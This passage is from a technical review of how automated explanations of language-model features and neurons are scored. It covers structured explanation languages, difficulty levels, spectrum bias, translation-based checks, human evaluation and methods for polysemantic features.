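A second approach is to measure the explanation instead of the activations. Free text works poorly for this because a wordy explanation may describe a very simple feature. For example, an ordinary explanation of one feature that responds to "54" described it in terms of years, times and numeric references associated with events.

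In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small language for writing explanations, named after regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The researchers chose the language's four main components after surveying thousands of features on Neuronpedia.

| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
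| Field | Any word or phrase in a category | "red" or "blue", for the category of colors |
| Context | Another component, but only in text about a given subject | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple", for colors in politics |

The explainer can put components in sequence, list alternatives or make a component optional. For a feature that is active on times of day followed by "p.m.", the explanation is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, which has two components. The explanation for a feature that responds to "54" has only one component, `[:symbol 54:]`.

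Boggust and colleagues generated explanations for 1,000 features per layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. In later layers, explanations had more components on average, and fewer had only one. Lexemes also became less common and fields more common. This agrees with the rise in token entropy in the later layers of the trained Pythia models. Both results are averages, so they don't measure how abstract any one feature is.

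The restricted language doesn't seem to make the explanations worse. If it did, the measure would be of little use. Using GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and scorer, Boggust and colleagues compared their explanations with free text on 100 features per layer. Scores were similar overall and often better than those from the 2023 OpenAI format, but the statistical support for this similarity is uneven. A test that allowed a 5% margin confirmed for every set of features that the structured explanations were no worse at generating activating text, but it confirmed this for detection only in GPT-2.

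The components also correspond fairly well to the external checks in this reference. A string search can check a symbol, and a dictionary can list the forms of a lexeme. A word list or a table of facts is enough for some fields, such as days of the week or cities in France. Other fields, and most contexts, require human judgment. A structured explanation therefore gives a rough idea of how far a feature is from the anchors, if the explanation is right.

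That condition is a serious weakness, because a language model writes the explanation after seeing only ten strongly activating passages, and a wrong explanation gives a wrong measure of complexity. For example, one feature is active on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but its explanation was `[:field musician:]`, which should also cover the word "guitarist". This explanation is short because it leaves out the restriction to names of famous people.

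The same feature can also be described with different numbers of components. `[:symbol fruit:]` has one and `[:symbol fruit:]|[:symbol Fruit:]` has two, but the language doesn't specify whether the first already covers the capitalized form. When Boggust and colleagues drew new samples of a feature's activating passages, the explanation was identical only 34% of the time. This was much better than the 12% and 0% for the two free-text methods, but a researcher should still count components over several draws. Even then, the count doesn't distinguish a simple field like "color" from a more complex one like "irony", because each is one component.

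### Sorting features by what triggers them

The third measure is a direct judgment of what kind of pattern activates the feature. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and human annotators to sort the same 100 features into four types, using the same instructions.

| Type of trigger | Example | Human annotators | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word or its close relatives | "run", "running", "ran" | 31% | 33% |
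| A concept expressed in different words | "support", "backed", "endorsed" | 42% | 38% |
| A role in context | Contrast, causation, explanation | 8% | 6% |
| Punctuation, numbers, function words, fragments or noise | A comma | 19% | 23% |

Zeng and colleagues take the close percentages as evidence that GPT-4o is reliable, but they don't report how often it and the annotators agreed on the type of an individual feature. The totals show that at least six features received different types, but they are compatible with any larger number of disagreements. Two annotators who assigned types at random in these proportions would agree on about 31 features. The evidence is better for the 1-to-5 scores for each feature's consistency, because the team compared these feature by feature and found that GPT-4o and the annotators gave identical scores for 91%.

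*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares GPT-4's feature labels with human judgments. GPT-4 classified features of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B as semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related or other, and two graduate students then checked 500 features per layer. They disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of features overall and changed the type of 11% of those it had called semantic.

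Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.58 for the "other" category. This suggests that a model can do most of the sorting, but that people should check the features it labels abstract, since a word feature wrongly placed in that group would make the scorer look better at abstraction than it is.

The last feature type in *ScopeSAE* combines commas, which are among the easiest features to check, with noise, which nobody can explain. A researcher would have to split this type to rank features by difficulty.

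The share of features that count as abstract depends largely on the test. In *ScopeSAE*, 44–50% of features were concepts or roles in context. *Beyond Token Scale* uses a stricter, blinded test, in which at least six of ten strongly activating passages from different documents must share a concept, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, may be enough to identify it. Only 17.2% of 1,000 latents from a standard SAE passed. The definitions aren't the only reason for the gap, because the studies used different models and *ScopeSAE* first removed features that were rarely or weakly active. Even so, researchers who report results for "abstract features" should say which test the features passed.

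Layer number is a poor guide to the difficulty of a particular feature, even though later layers have more complex features on average. Zeng and colleagues trained an SAE that takes each token's activations from whichever layer matters most for predicting the next token. For concept features, 75% of those activations came from the earliest third of the layers it could choose from, while punctuation, fragments and noise drew on the latest third more than any other type did. This doesn't contradict the average trend, because the layer that matters most for a prediction may not be the one where a concept is clearest.

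### Reporting scores by level of difficulty

The next table shows roughly where the three measures would put some features. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Feature | Token entropy | Structured explanation | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "short" | Near zero | One symbol | Word |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Near zero | Three symbols | Word |
| Arabic script | High | One field | Unclear |
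| Cities in France | Moderate | One field | Concept |
| No consistent pattern | High | Long or incoherent | Noise |

It is better to group these features into a few levels of difficulty by type of trigger, which is closest to what a scorer has to recognize, and to report token entropy and the number of components within each level. No single column puts the features in a sensible order of difficulty. Features that rank differently on different measures, such as "stop", deserve a closer look. The researcher should set the levels before seeing any scores, because it is easy to reclassify failures as hard features afterwards.

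The scores then belong in separate rows. In the following invented example, two scorers each rank the reference explanation first for 179 of 200 features.

| Level (invented data) | Features | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 100 | 98% | 89% |
| Category with a word list | 60 | 95% | 90% |
| Concept in varied wording | 30 | 70% | 90% |
| Role in context | 10 | 30% | 90% |
| **All features** | **200** | **89.5%** | **89.5%** |

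The scorers look interchangeable on average. Scorer A is slightly better on words and lists, but it gets most features at the hardest level wrong. Half of the sample is single-word features, so these errors lower its total by only seven features.

The average also depends on the mix of features in the sample. If the four levels made up 20%, 30%, 40% and 10% of the features, scorer A would fall to 79% while scorer B stayed at 90%. A published average is hard to use without knowing that mix. The separate rows let readers recalculate the average for a mix like their own.

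Each row also needs enough features. With three successes out of ten, scorer A's true rate on the last level could be between about 7% and 65%, so ten features are enough to show a problem but not to measure its size. If 6–8% of features respond to a role in context, as in *ScopeSAE*, 200 random features would include only 12 to 16 of them, so the researcher would have to search for more deliberately.

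## From crisp features to abstract ones

Researchers can fill in a row of such a table only if they have some way to check the features in it. No rule, word list or table of facts identifies deception or sarcasm, so anyone who trusts a scorer on features like these is relying on an argument:

1. The scorer is accurate on anchors.
2. Abstract features don't differ from anchors in ways that change the scorer's errors.
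3. Therefore the scorer is accurate on abstract features.

The methods described so far can test the first premise. The second premise is only partly true, because some errors are unrelated to what a feature means, while others depend entirely on it.

### Shared errors and new ones

| Source of error | Arabic script | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| A metric that is too lenient on broad explanations | Yes | Yes |
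| Luck in the draw of passages | Yes | Yes |
| A layout that gives the answers away | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreement about what the concept covers | Hardly ever | Often |
| Mistakes about whether a passage shows the concept | Hardly ever | Often |
| The same mistake by the explainer and the scorer | Hardly ever | Unknown |

The first three errors come from the procedure. For example, balanced accuracy barely penalizes an explanation that covers twice as many tokens as the rare feature it describes, whatever that feature is about. A test on anchors can reveal this kind of error for all features at once.

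Fixing it is harder for abstract features, though. A researcher can test whether a scorer tells "Arabic script" from "non-Latin scripts" by searching for Russian text by its character codes. Testing whether it tells "lying" from "dishonesty" requires passages about theft or cheating in which nobody lies, and someone has to read each one to make sure.

The other errors depend on the concept. Suppose the explanation is "deception" and one passage is a history of wartime espionage. The history is about deception but doesn't deceive anyone, so careful readers could disagree about whether it counts. This matters in practice because Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to discussions of a concept as well as to examples of it.

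If a deception feature is active on five examples of deception and five discussions of it, a scorer that accepts only the examples will have a balanced accuracy of 0.75, even if it makes no other mistakes, while one that accepts both will score 1. Both readings of "deception" are reasonable. A feature for Arabic script doesn't have this problem, because an English essay about the script needn't contain any Arabic characters.

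A test on Arabic script also can't show how often the explainer and the scorer make the same mistake, such as mistaking sincere but exaggerated praise for sarcasm, because language models presumably almost never confuse Arabic with something else.

### The case for extending the result

There is still a reasonable case for the second premise. The scorer uses the same model, prompt, formula and sampling method for every feature. Abstract concepts also aren't always harder for a language model, which can be worse at spelling than at topics. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who tested explanations of Gemma 2 2B features in 2026, give the example of a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" but whose automatic explanation was "short substrings". A scorer that does badly on a spelling anchor might do well on a feature for tourism.

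The case is stronger if the anchors get steadily harder, for example from the word "short", to "stop" after "don't", to cities in France. A scorer that ranks the reference explanation first 95% of the time at every level is less likely to do much worse at the next one. If its accuracy drops from 98% to 90% to 75%, the second premise has already failed.

Computer code could provide an even harder level, because some fairly abstract ideas can be checked exactly in code. Templeton and colleagues studied code for this reason. They found one feature that was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs, so they concluded that it represents errors in code. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including one that did so only by calling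 another function.

A researcher could run the code to see whether it fails or whether a function adds, and use the results as an external check. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features represent different kinds of code error, so "errors in code" may be too broad a reference explanation for any one of them. They also worked on a proprietary model, so other researchers would have to find similar features in an open one.

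Even code features differ from abstract ones such as sarcasm. Sarcasm is difficult to judge partly because there often isn't a definite answer, whereas there is one for whether a program will fail, even though it can be difficult to tell. Using harder anchors can't remove this difference, because a feature only counts as an anchor if it has an exact check.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

A medical test can do well on clear cases and worse on doubtful ones. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent a test's performance if it includes too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Later researchers called this spectrum bias.

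Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how the spectrum effect arises. Doctors diagnose many diseases by a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar, and every measurement has some error. A small error can change the diagnosis of someone near the cutoff but not of someone far from it. A study that compares hospital patients with healthy volunteers includes few people near the cutoff, so the test looks more accurate than it will be in general use.

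One simulation modeled a disease that affects 20% of people. When the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, the test detected 98% of the ill and cleared 99% of the healthy. When everyone was on a single bell curve, with many people near the cutoff, it detected 85% of the ill and cleared 95% of the healthy.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect on real blood samples. They ran several COVID antibody tests on 856 samples from residents of a German county and compared the results with a laboratory measure of how well each sample blocked the virus. When they removed the 241 samples with intermediate values and recalculated, the share of positive samples that one test detected rose from 85.3% to 95.9%, and another test's share rose from 93.9% to 100%. The new results were close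 to the manufacturers' own figures.

Anchors are like the samples that remained. Few passages are borderline cases of Arabic script, while a sarcasm feature has borderline cases such as dry humour, affectionate teasing and quotations of other people's sarcasm.

Top-and-random sampling makes this worse because it picks clear cases even for an abstract feature. The strongest activations tend to be typical examples, and most random passages are unrelated to the concept. Sampling from the whole range of activations would include some of the doubtful cases.

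The medical comparison may understate the problem. The antibody tests had to detect the same thing in both sets of samples, whereas going from Arabic script to sarcasm changes the concept as well as the mix of cases. Showing that a score works for Arabic script is therefore only weak evidence that it works for sarcasm, much as a doctor's skill at spotting broken bones on X-rays is only weak evidence of skill at diagnosing depression.

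### How much a change in the errors matters

Suppose a scorer accepts 95% of right explanations and 5% of wrong ones on anchors. All numbers in this example are invented. The table shows what share of accepted explanations are right, depending on what share of all explanations were right and whether the scorer accepts more than 5% of the wrong ones.

| Candidates that are right | Scorer accepts 5% of wrong ones | Scorer accepts 20% of wrong ones |
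|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 98% |
| 40% | 93% | 76% |

In the bottom row, 400 of every 1,000 candidates are right. The scorer accepts 380 of those and 30 of the 600 wrong ones, so 93% of the candidates it accepts (380 of 410) are right. If it accepted 20% of the wrong ones, or 120, that share would fall to 76% (380 of 500).

Either change alone does limited damage, but both are likely for abstract features, which are harder to explain and to score. A test on simple anchors measures neither change.

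Parkhamchuk and Payne provide some evidence on the starting share. They read the automatic explanations of the first 50 features in a Gemma 2 SAE and rejected 19. Three of the 19 were only unclear or too long, so 34 of the 50, or 68%, were right by their standards. With that share, 98% of the explanations the scorer accepts would be right if it accepted 5% of the wrong ones, and 91% if it accepted 20%. They didn't report the share separately for abstract features, where it is probably lower.

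Repeated attempts can also raise the false acceptance rate. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that revises its explanations, and on one feature it tried rephrasing 45 times, seeking a 2% improvement in the score. If each of ten wrong explanations had an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Rephrasings of one idea aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a calibration that scores each explanation once doesn't measure the false acceptance rate for repeated attempts.

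### From a rule to a model's rating

When Anthropic's researchers moved from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, they lacked rules for the more abstract features. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood ratios used for Arabic and DNA don't generalize to such features. They instead gave Claude 3 Opus a proposed description and a passage with the activating text highlighted, and asked it for a rating from 0 to 3.

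| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a distant part of the passage |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to text nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports about 1,000 ratings for each of four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The strongest activations fit the descriptions very well, but weaker ones fit less well. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

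This measures specificity, but it lacks the main protection of the usual scores, which is that the measured activations can prove the scorer wrong. Here the model is told that the feature was active and only judges whether the description fits. If it rates an espionage novel as a 3 for "deception", no measurement can show that the rating is wrong, so a lenient rater produces a high specificity.

Comparisons between ratings are more reliable than the ratings themselves. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen SAE features got higher ratings than randomly chosen neurons, and a rater that inflated both equally couldn't have produced that difference. Equal inflation also couldn't have produced the drop in ratings at weak activations. Templeton and colleagues also checked a number of ratings by hand and found them generally correct.

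"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives detailed results for four features, which were chosen because they were straightforward, to make the automatic ratings more reliable. The results therefore don't show how well the ratings work on the paper's deception and sarcasm features. A simple first step would have been to compare the ratings for the Golden Gate Bridge feature with a search for the bridge's name, before relying on ratings for features that no such search can check.

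Sensitivity was even harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. Templeton and colleagues say this gets more difficult the more abstract the feature is. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on each sentence.

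### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

That small check relies on the idea that a concept present in a sentence should also be present in a faithful translation. A researcher can use this idea without being able to define the concept. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, by Sripad Karne of Columbia University, builds a full experiment on it using Serbian's two alphabets, one of which can be converted into the other with a fixed table.

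Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, about 100 each from news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence had four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin letters and Serbian in Cyrillic. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English, Russian and Cyrillic Serbian versions, and the fixed table produced the Latin Serbian paraphrases. Native speakers then checked the paraphrases. They accepted 96% of the English ones unchanged but only 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest.

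Karne first tested whether any features follow meaning across languages, recording which SAE features in Gemma 3 27B were active on the last token of each text and measuring their overlap with the ratio Verma and colleagues used. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.73, far more than Verma and colleagues found, but they counted only language-specific features, and their rewritten text was in a form that models rarely see.

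Karne then tested the Claude-written labels that Neuronpedia supplied for individual features. A feature qualified for a given sentence if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and if a second Claude model classified its label as a claim about content rather than spelling, script or language. Nearly 2,300 features at four layers qualified, making 6,843 feature-sentence pairs. Karne counted a miss if the feature was inactive on another version of the sentence.

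| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases and about four times as many of the Serbian sentences (30.1%, averaged over the two scripts). The comparison favours English, because each paraphrase rewords a sentence on which the feature had to be active to qualify, so Karne treats the gap as an upper bound. Russian has the same advantage, and the Serbian miss rate is only about twice the Russian one.

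The ratio between the scripts doesn't have this problem, because the selection used neither Serbian version. The two versions have the same words in the same order, so a feature that tracked only meaning would miss both equally often. At layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.48. At layer 16 there was no clear difference. Labels from a second model, Gemini, gave almost the same ratios.

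Karne suggests this is because features work best on the kinds of text a model has seen most, and Serbian Cyrillic is probably rare in training data. Cyrillic also takes about 15% more tokens for the same text, which is another possible explanation. The difference in token counts accounted for only 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but that calculation averaged over all layers and included every active feature, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect on these features at layer 53.

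The rise with depth also needs some caution, because the features at layer 16 were active on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, compared with about 5% at layer 53. A feature active this often will be active on some translations by chance, which hides misses at layer 16.

A more serious caveat comes from Karne's own inspection of 60 misses. The label fit the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of these cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. A feature labelled "mice" missed a sentence about diabetic mice, which is a clear failure. Another, labelled "emergency preparedness", missed a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but that label was already wrong in English, where the feature was active.

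If 58% holds at layer 53, only about 17 of the 30 percentage points are cases where the feature missed a concept that was actually present. The English figure would presumably shrink too. The 58% is rough, because Karne was the only annotator and could see which script the feature had missed.

The experiment has other limits. It covers three languages, two of them closely related, and Karne tested the labels only on Gemma models. It also reads activations only at the last token, so a feature could be active in the middle of a Serbian sentence and still count as a miss. Where a specific feature is inactive, a more general one might be active instead. Finally, the paper cites deception as a reason the problem matters, but its example labels are mostly topics, such as "tourism" and "diseases and conditions". Sarcasm would be harder to test this way, because a translation can easily lose it.

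Karne tested features and labels, but the same sentences could test a scorer. Suppose a scorer judges 100 English passages and their translations against the explanation "deception", and gives different answers for 20 of the pairs. If the translations are faithful, one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 of its 200 answers, or 10%, are mistakes. Nobody has to decide which passages are deceptive to work out this minimum. But agreement between the versions would not show that the scorer is right, because it could make the same mistake in both languages.

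### People as the check

The obvious substitute for a rule is human judgment. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call human evaluation the gold standard and measure how well language models match it. They showed a judge five short passages, four of which activated the same latent, and asked which was the intruder. Each set of four came from a single tenth of the latent's activation range, so the test covered weak activations as well as strong ones.

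People found the intruder 64% of the time on 105 latents, where guessing would give 20%. On the strongest activations, they found it 78% of the time. Human scores correlated at 0.83 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, while two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other on 40 latents. For Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, the correlation with human scores was only 0.52. Human scores also correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, which is a reason to be careful with detection when human judgment is the standard.

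These numbers don't validate explanation scores on abstract features, though they are encouraging for strong models. The judges never saw an explanation. They showed they could tell activating passages from others, which is possible without having the right description, or any description, in mind. The marks may also have helped, because the intruder's were on random tokens, which could look odd even to someone who hadn't recognized the concept. The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and the 105 latents came from a model with only 135 million parameters, which may not have many features as abstract as deception.

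To check a scorer on such a feature, people would have to label passages for the concept without knowing which ones activate the feature. Their labels will contain mistakes, but there is a way to allow for that. If people mislabel a share $e$ of the passages, and the scorer is right about a share $a$ and makes its mistakes independently, the two will agree on a share

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

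If 10% of the labels are wrong ($e = 0.1$), a scorer that agrees with the labels 86% of the time is correct 95% of the time. The researcher can estimate $e$ by having two people label the same passages. If each person mislabels 10% of them and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82%.

For sarcasm, it is a strong assumption that people and models make independent errors. They probably misjudge many of the same passages, in which case the formula overstates how good the scorer is. Some passages may have no right answer, and for those it would be more honest to report the share of people who accepted the passage as sarcastic than to force a label on it.

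People can also write explanations instead of judging passages, but they appear to do poorly at it. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers explain 27 Gemma 2 features, using Neuronpedia and their own experiments on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored their explanations along with those from the agent and the delphi pipeline.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
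|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The embedding score uses text similarity instead of a model's yes-or-no answers. The headline comparison is between the experts' detection score, 58%, and delphi's average of three scores, 84%. The gap is large both on detection alone (58% to 85%) and on the averages (68% to 84%).

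The gap can't show whether the experts scored low because they misunderstood the feature or because the scorer misapplied what they wrote. The experts also had instructions to cover edge cases, set precise boundaries and mention effects on the model's output, none of which the scorer rewards. Haiku, the scorer, had also written delphi's explanations, so it may have applied its own phrasing more easily.

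One of the 27 features is simple enough to show that the scorer was almost certainly at fault for the experts' low score. The delphi explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and their explanation scored 59%. Every passage that contains "so far" fits both explanations, so a perfect reader would accept the same activating passages with either one. The experts' version could lose points only on inactive passages that contain "thus far" or "to date". Unless the test was full of such passages, both explanations should have scored close to 97.5%.

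This failure occurs on a crisp feature, and most anchor tests would miss it because their reference explanations are as short as "text in Arabic script". Abstract features often need longer explanations with several conditions, so a calibration meant to support claims about such features should include anchors with long reference explanations, even where short ones would do.

The scores also fell as features became less tied to one token. The delphi average was 89.5% for the five features with at least half of their activation on a single token, and 76.2% for the five whose activation was most spread out. Parkhamchuk and Payne take their results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores, since many may have no clean description. But a scorer that gets worse on such features would also produce this drop.

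The experts explained another feature as responding to grammatical words in nonstandard uses. Their explanation seemed accurate when they tested it by hand, but it scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. A string search can't show whether the explanation or the scorer caused the low score, but people who had no part in writing the explanation could apply it to the same test passages without seeing the activations. If they scored 90%, the problem would be the scorer. If they also scored 30%, the explanation would be wrong, or at least too hard for anyone else to use.

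## From crisp features to polysemantic ones

Deception and sarcasm are hard to judge, but each is one concept. A polysemantic feature responds to two or more unrelated concepts. Researchers choose anchors for having a single meaning, so anchors can't show how a scorer handles a polysemantic feature. No anchor's reference explanation joins unrelated things with "or", so a scorer could rank the explanations of every anchor correctly and still treat "Arabic script or base64" as requiring both at once, or check only for Arabic script.

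The missing-labels test partly fills this gap, since it shows whether a metric penalizes an explanation that names only one of a feature's concepts. But it takes the labels as given, so it can't show whether a scorer's test passages contain the other concept.

### One explanation for two meanings

Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens in a sample, 60 of them Arabic and 40 base64, and the explanation is "Arabic script". If the feature is active on every Arabic token in the sample, then

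$$\text{specificity} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.6 \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{60}{60} = 1 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 1}{0.6 + 1} = 0.75$$

A detection test with one passage for each active token, plus inactive passages without any Arabic, would give a balanced accuracy of (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. The scorer can easily distinguish base64 from Arabic script, and each base64 passage it rejects correctly lowers the score.

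Now suppose the scorer receives only the 20 strongest activations, all Arabic. Specificity and balanced accuracy are both 1, so the explanation looks perfect even though it leaves out 40% of the active tokens. A better scorer wouldn't help, because the test contains no base64 to reject.

If activation strength had nothing to do with meaning, the chance that all 20 would be Arabic would be about 1 in 130,000. But strength often depends on meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that a neuron's activations for different concepts form distinct, often bell-shaped distributions with minimal overlap. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested news articles about four subjects and found that some neurons and SAE latents had a separate range for each subject, but others had ranges that overlapped completely. Where the ranges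 are separate, the strongest activations will show only one of the meanings.

### The BERT illusion

People made a similar mistake before language models wrote explanations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and took 768 numbers per sentence from its last layer. For each neuron they examined, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly. The apparent meaning of neuron 221 depended on the collection.

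| Collection | Typical sentences among the strongest |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | Begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. When two annotators checked sets of the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, both found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% of randomly drawn ones. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

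Pooling the collections might not have helped much. In 62% of comparisons between two collections, one collection's top ten activations were all stronger than the other's, so a pooled top-ten list would have shown only the stronger collection's pattern.

Random directions in BERT's activations produced patterns just as often as neurons did (82%), so neuron 221 doesn't necessarily have three meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the annotators sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. They also suggest that each collection occupies its own region of activation space, with similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction will then tend to resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. Some directions did have a consistent meaning, however. For 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as activation rose within one collection.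 This held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since they concern whole-sentence activations in a 2018 model. But explanations still depend on the collection of text used to produce them. In a 2026 example, the Pythia SAE latent got explanations about disease on ordinary text and about computer viruses on code.

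SAEs seem to reduce the mixing of concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues measured this with labelled datasets, so their results don't depend on a language model's judgment. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 neurons or SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B with the highest average activation. About 38% of the listed neurons were on all four lists, compared with about 18% of the listed latents from an SAE with 16,000 latents and a smaller share from one with 65,000. A latent could be on all four lists and still have a single clear meaning, for example if it tracks position in the text, so this overlap doesn't prove polysemanticity.

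Their second measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a neuron's activations for different concepts fall in different ranges. It rose from 0.34 for the model's own neurons to 0.54 and 0.60 for the two SAEs. A feature that is strongly active on Arabic and weakly active on base64 would score well on this measure, even though its strongest activations are misleading about what it responds to.

### Giving a feature several explanations

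In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues produce five explanations for every feature. They collect 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations and sort them by content into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each group from the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. If the five descriptions are nearly identical, the feature probably has one meaning. For the Arabic and base64 feature, the base64 excerpts should form their own group if they activate the feature strongly enough to reach the top 1%.

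The team scores a description by having a language model write texts that fit it, then using AUC to measure how well the feature's activations separate those texts from ordinary ones.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 small SAE | Gemma 2 SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
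| An earlier method, one description | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The first row overstates PRISM's advantage because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. When the team gave GPT-2 XL neurons the descriptions of other neurons, the best of five scored 0.65, while the average was 0.52. Relative to those baselines, PRISM's lead over OpenAI's 2023 explanations shrinks from 0.21 to roughly 0.08. The gain is real but modest, and PRISM shows none on the SAEs.

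Omissions also don't lower the score. If all five descriptions of the Arabic and base64 feature were "Arabic script", each would score close to 1, because Arabic text activates the feature.

Besides the shuffled descriptions, Kopf and colleagues tried describing groups of random sentences, which lowered the best-of-five score to 0.68. One co-author also labelled the groups for six features without seeing the model's descriptions, and rated how varied each feature was. These ratings correlated highly with the automatic measure, but six features is a very small sample. The study used no external check.

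*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary. GPT-4o drafts broad explanations of a neuron and splits them into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings. GPT-4o then revises one explanation per group for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round and keeping the one with the best simulation score.

The tests covered 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. Revision raised the average correlation in every layer. The layer averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 before revision and from 0.39 to 0.66 after it. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

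These counts probably overstate how many unrelated meanings the neurons have, because the method groups statements about a neuron instead of the passages that activate it. One Llama neuron got three explanations: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and the names of any towns. Each is broader than the one before, so they could all describe one meaning. Testing the neuron on a list of place names would show which explanation fits best. Another neuron got six explanations. Two were about the "#" that starts a comment in code, and another mentioned oddly placed double curly braces. The method seems to use those braces to mark activating tokens for GPT-4o, so this explanation may describe the prompt rather than the neuron.

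*NeuronScope* mainly compares its method with a version without revision, and compares it with another team's method only through examples. Choosing the best of up to 40 candidates also favors those that scored well by chance, so if the final scores come from the same passages that guided the choice, part of the improvement is due to chance. *NeuronScope* has no external check either.

### Separate scores for separate failures

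*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps one description per feature but gives each description four scores. A feature may have several unrelated meanings, as long as its description covers all of them.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than random texts do |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural passages that show the concept have higher activations than those that don't |
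| Purity | Whether the passages with the strongest activations all show the concept |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept more often |

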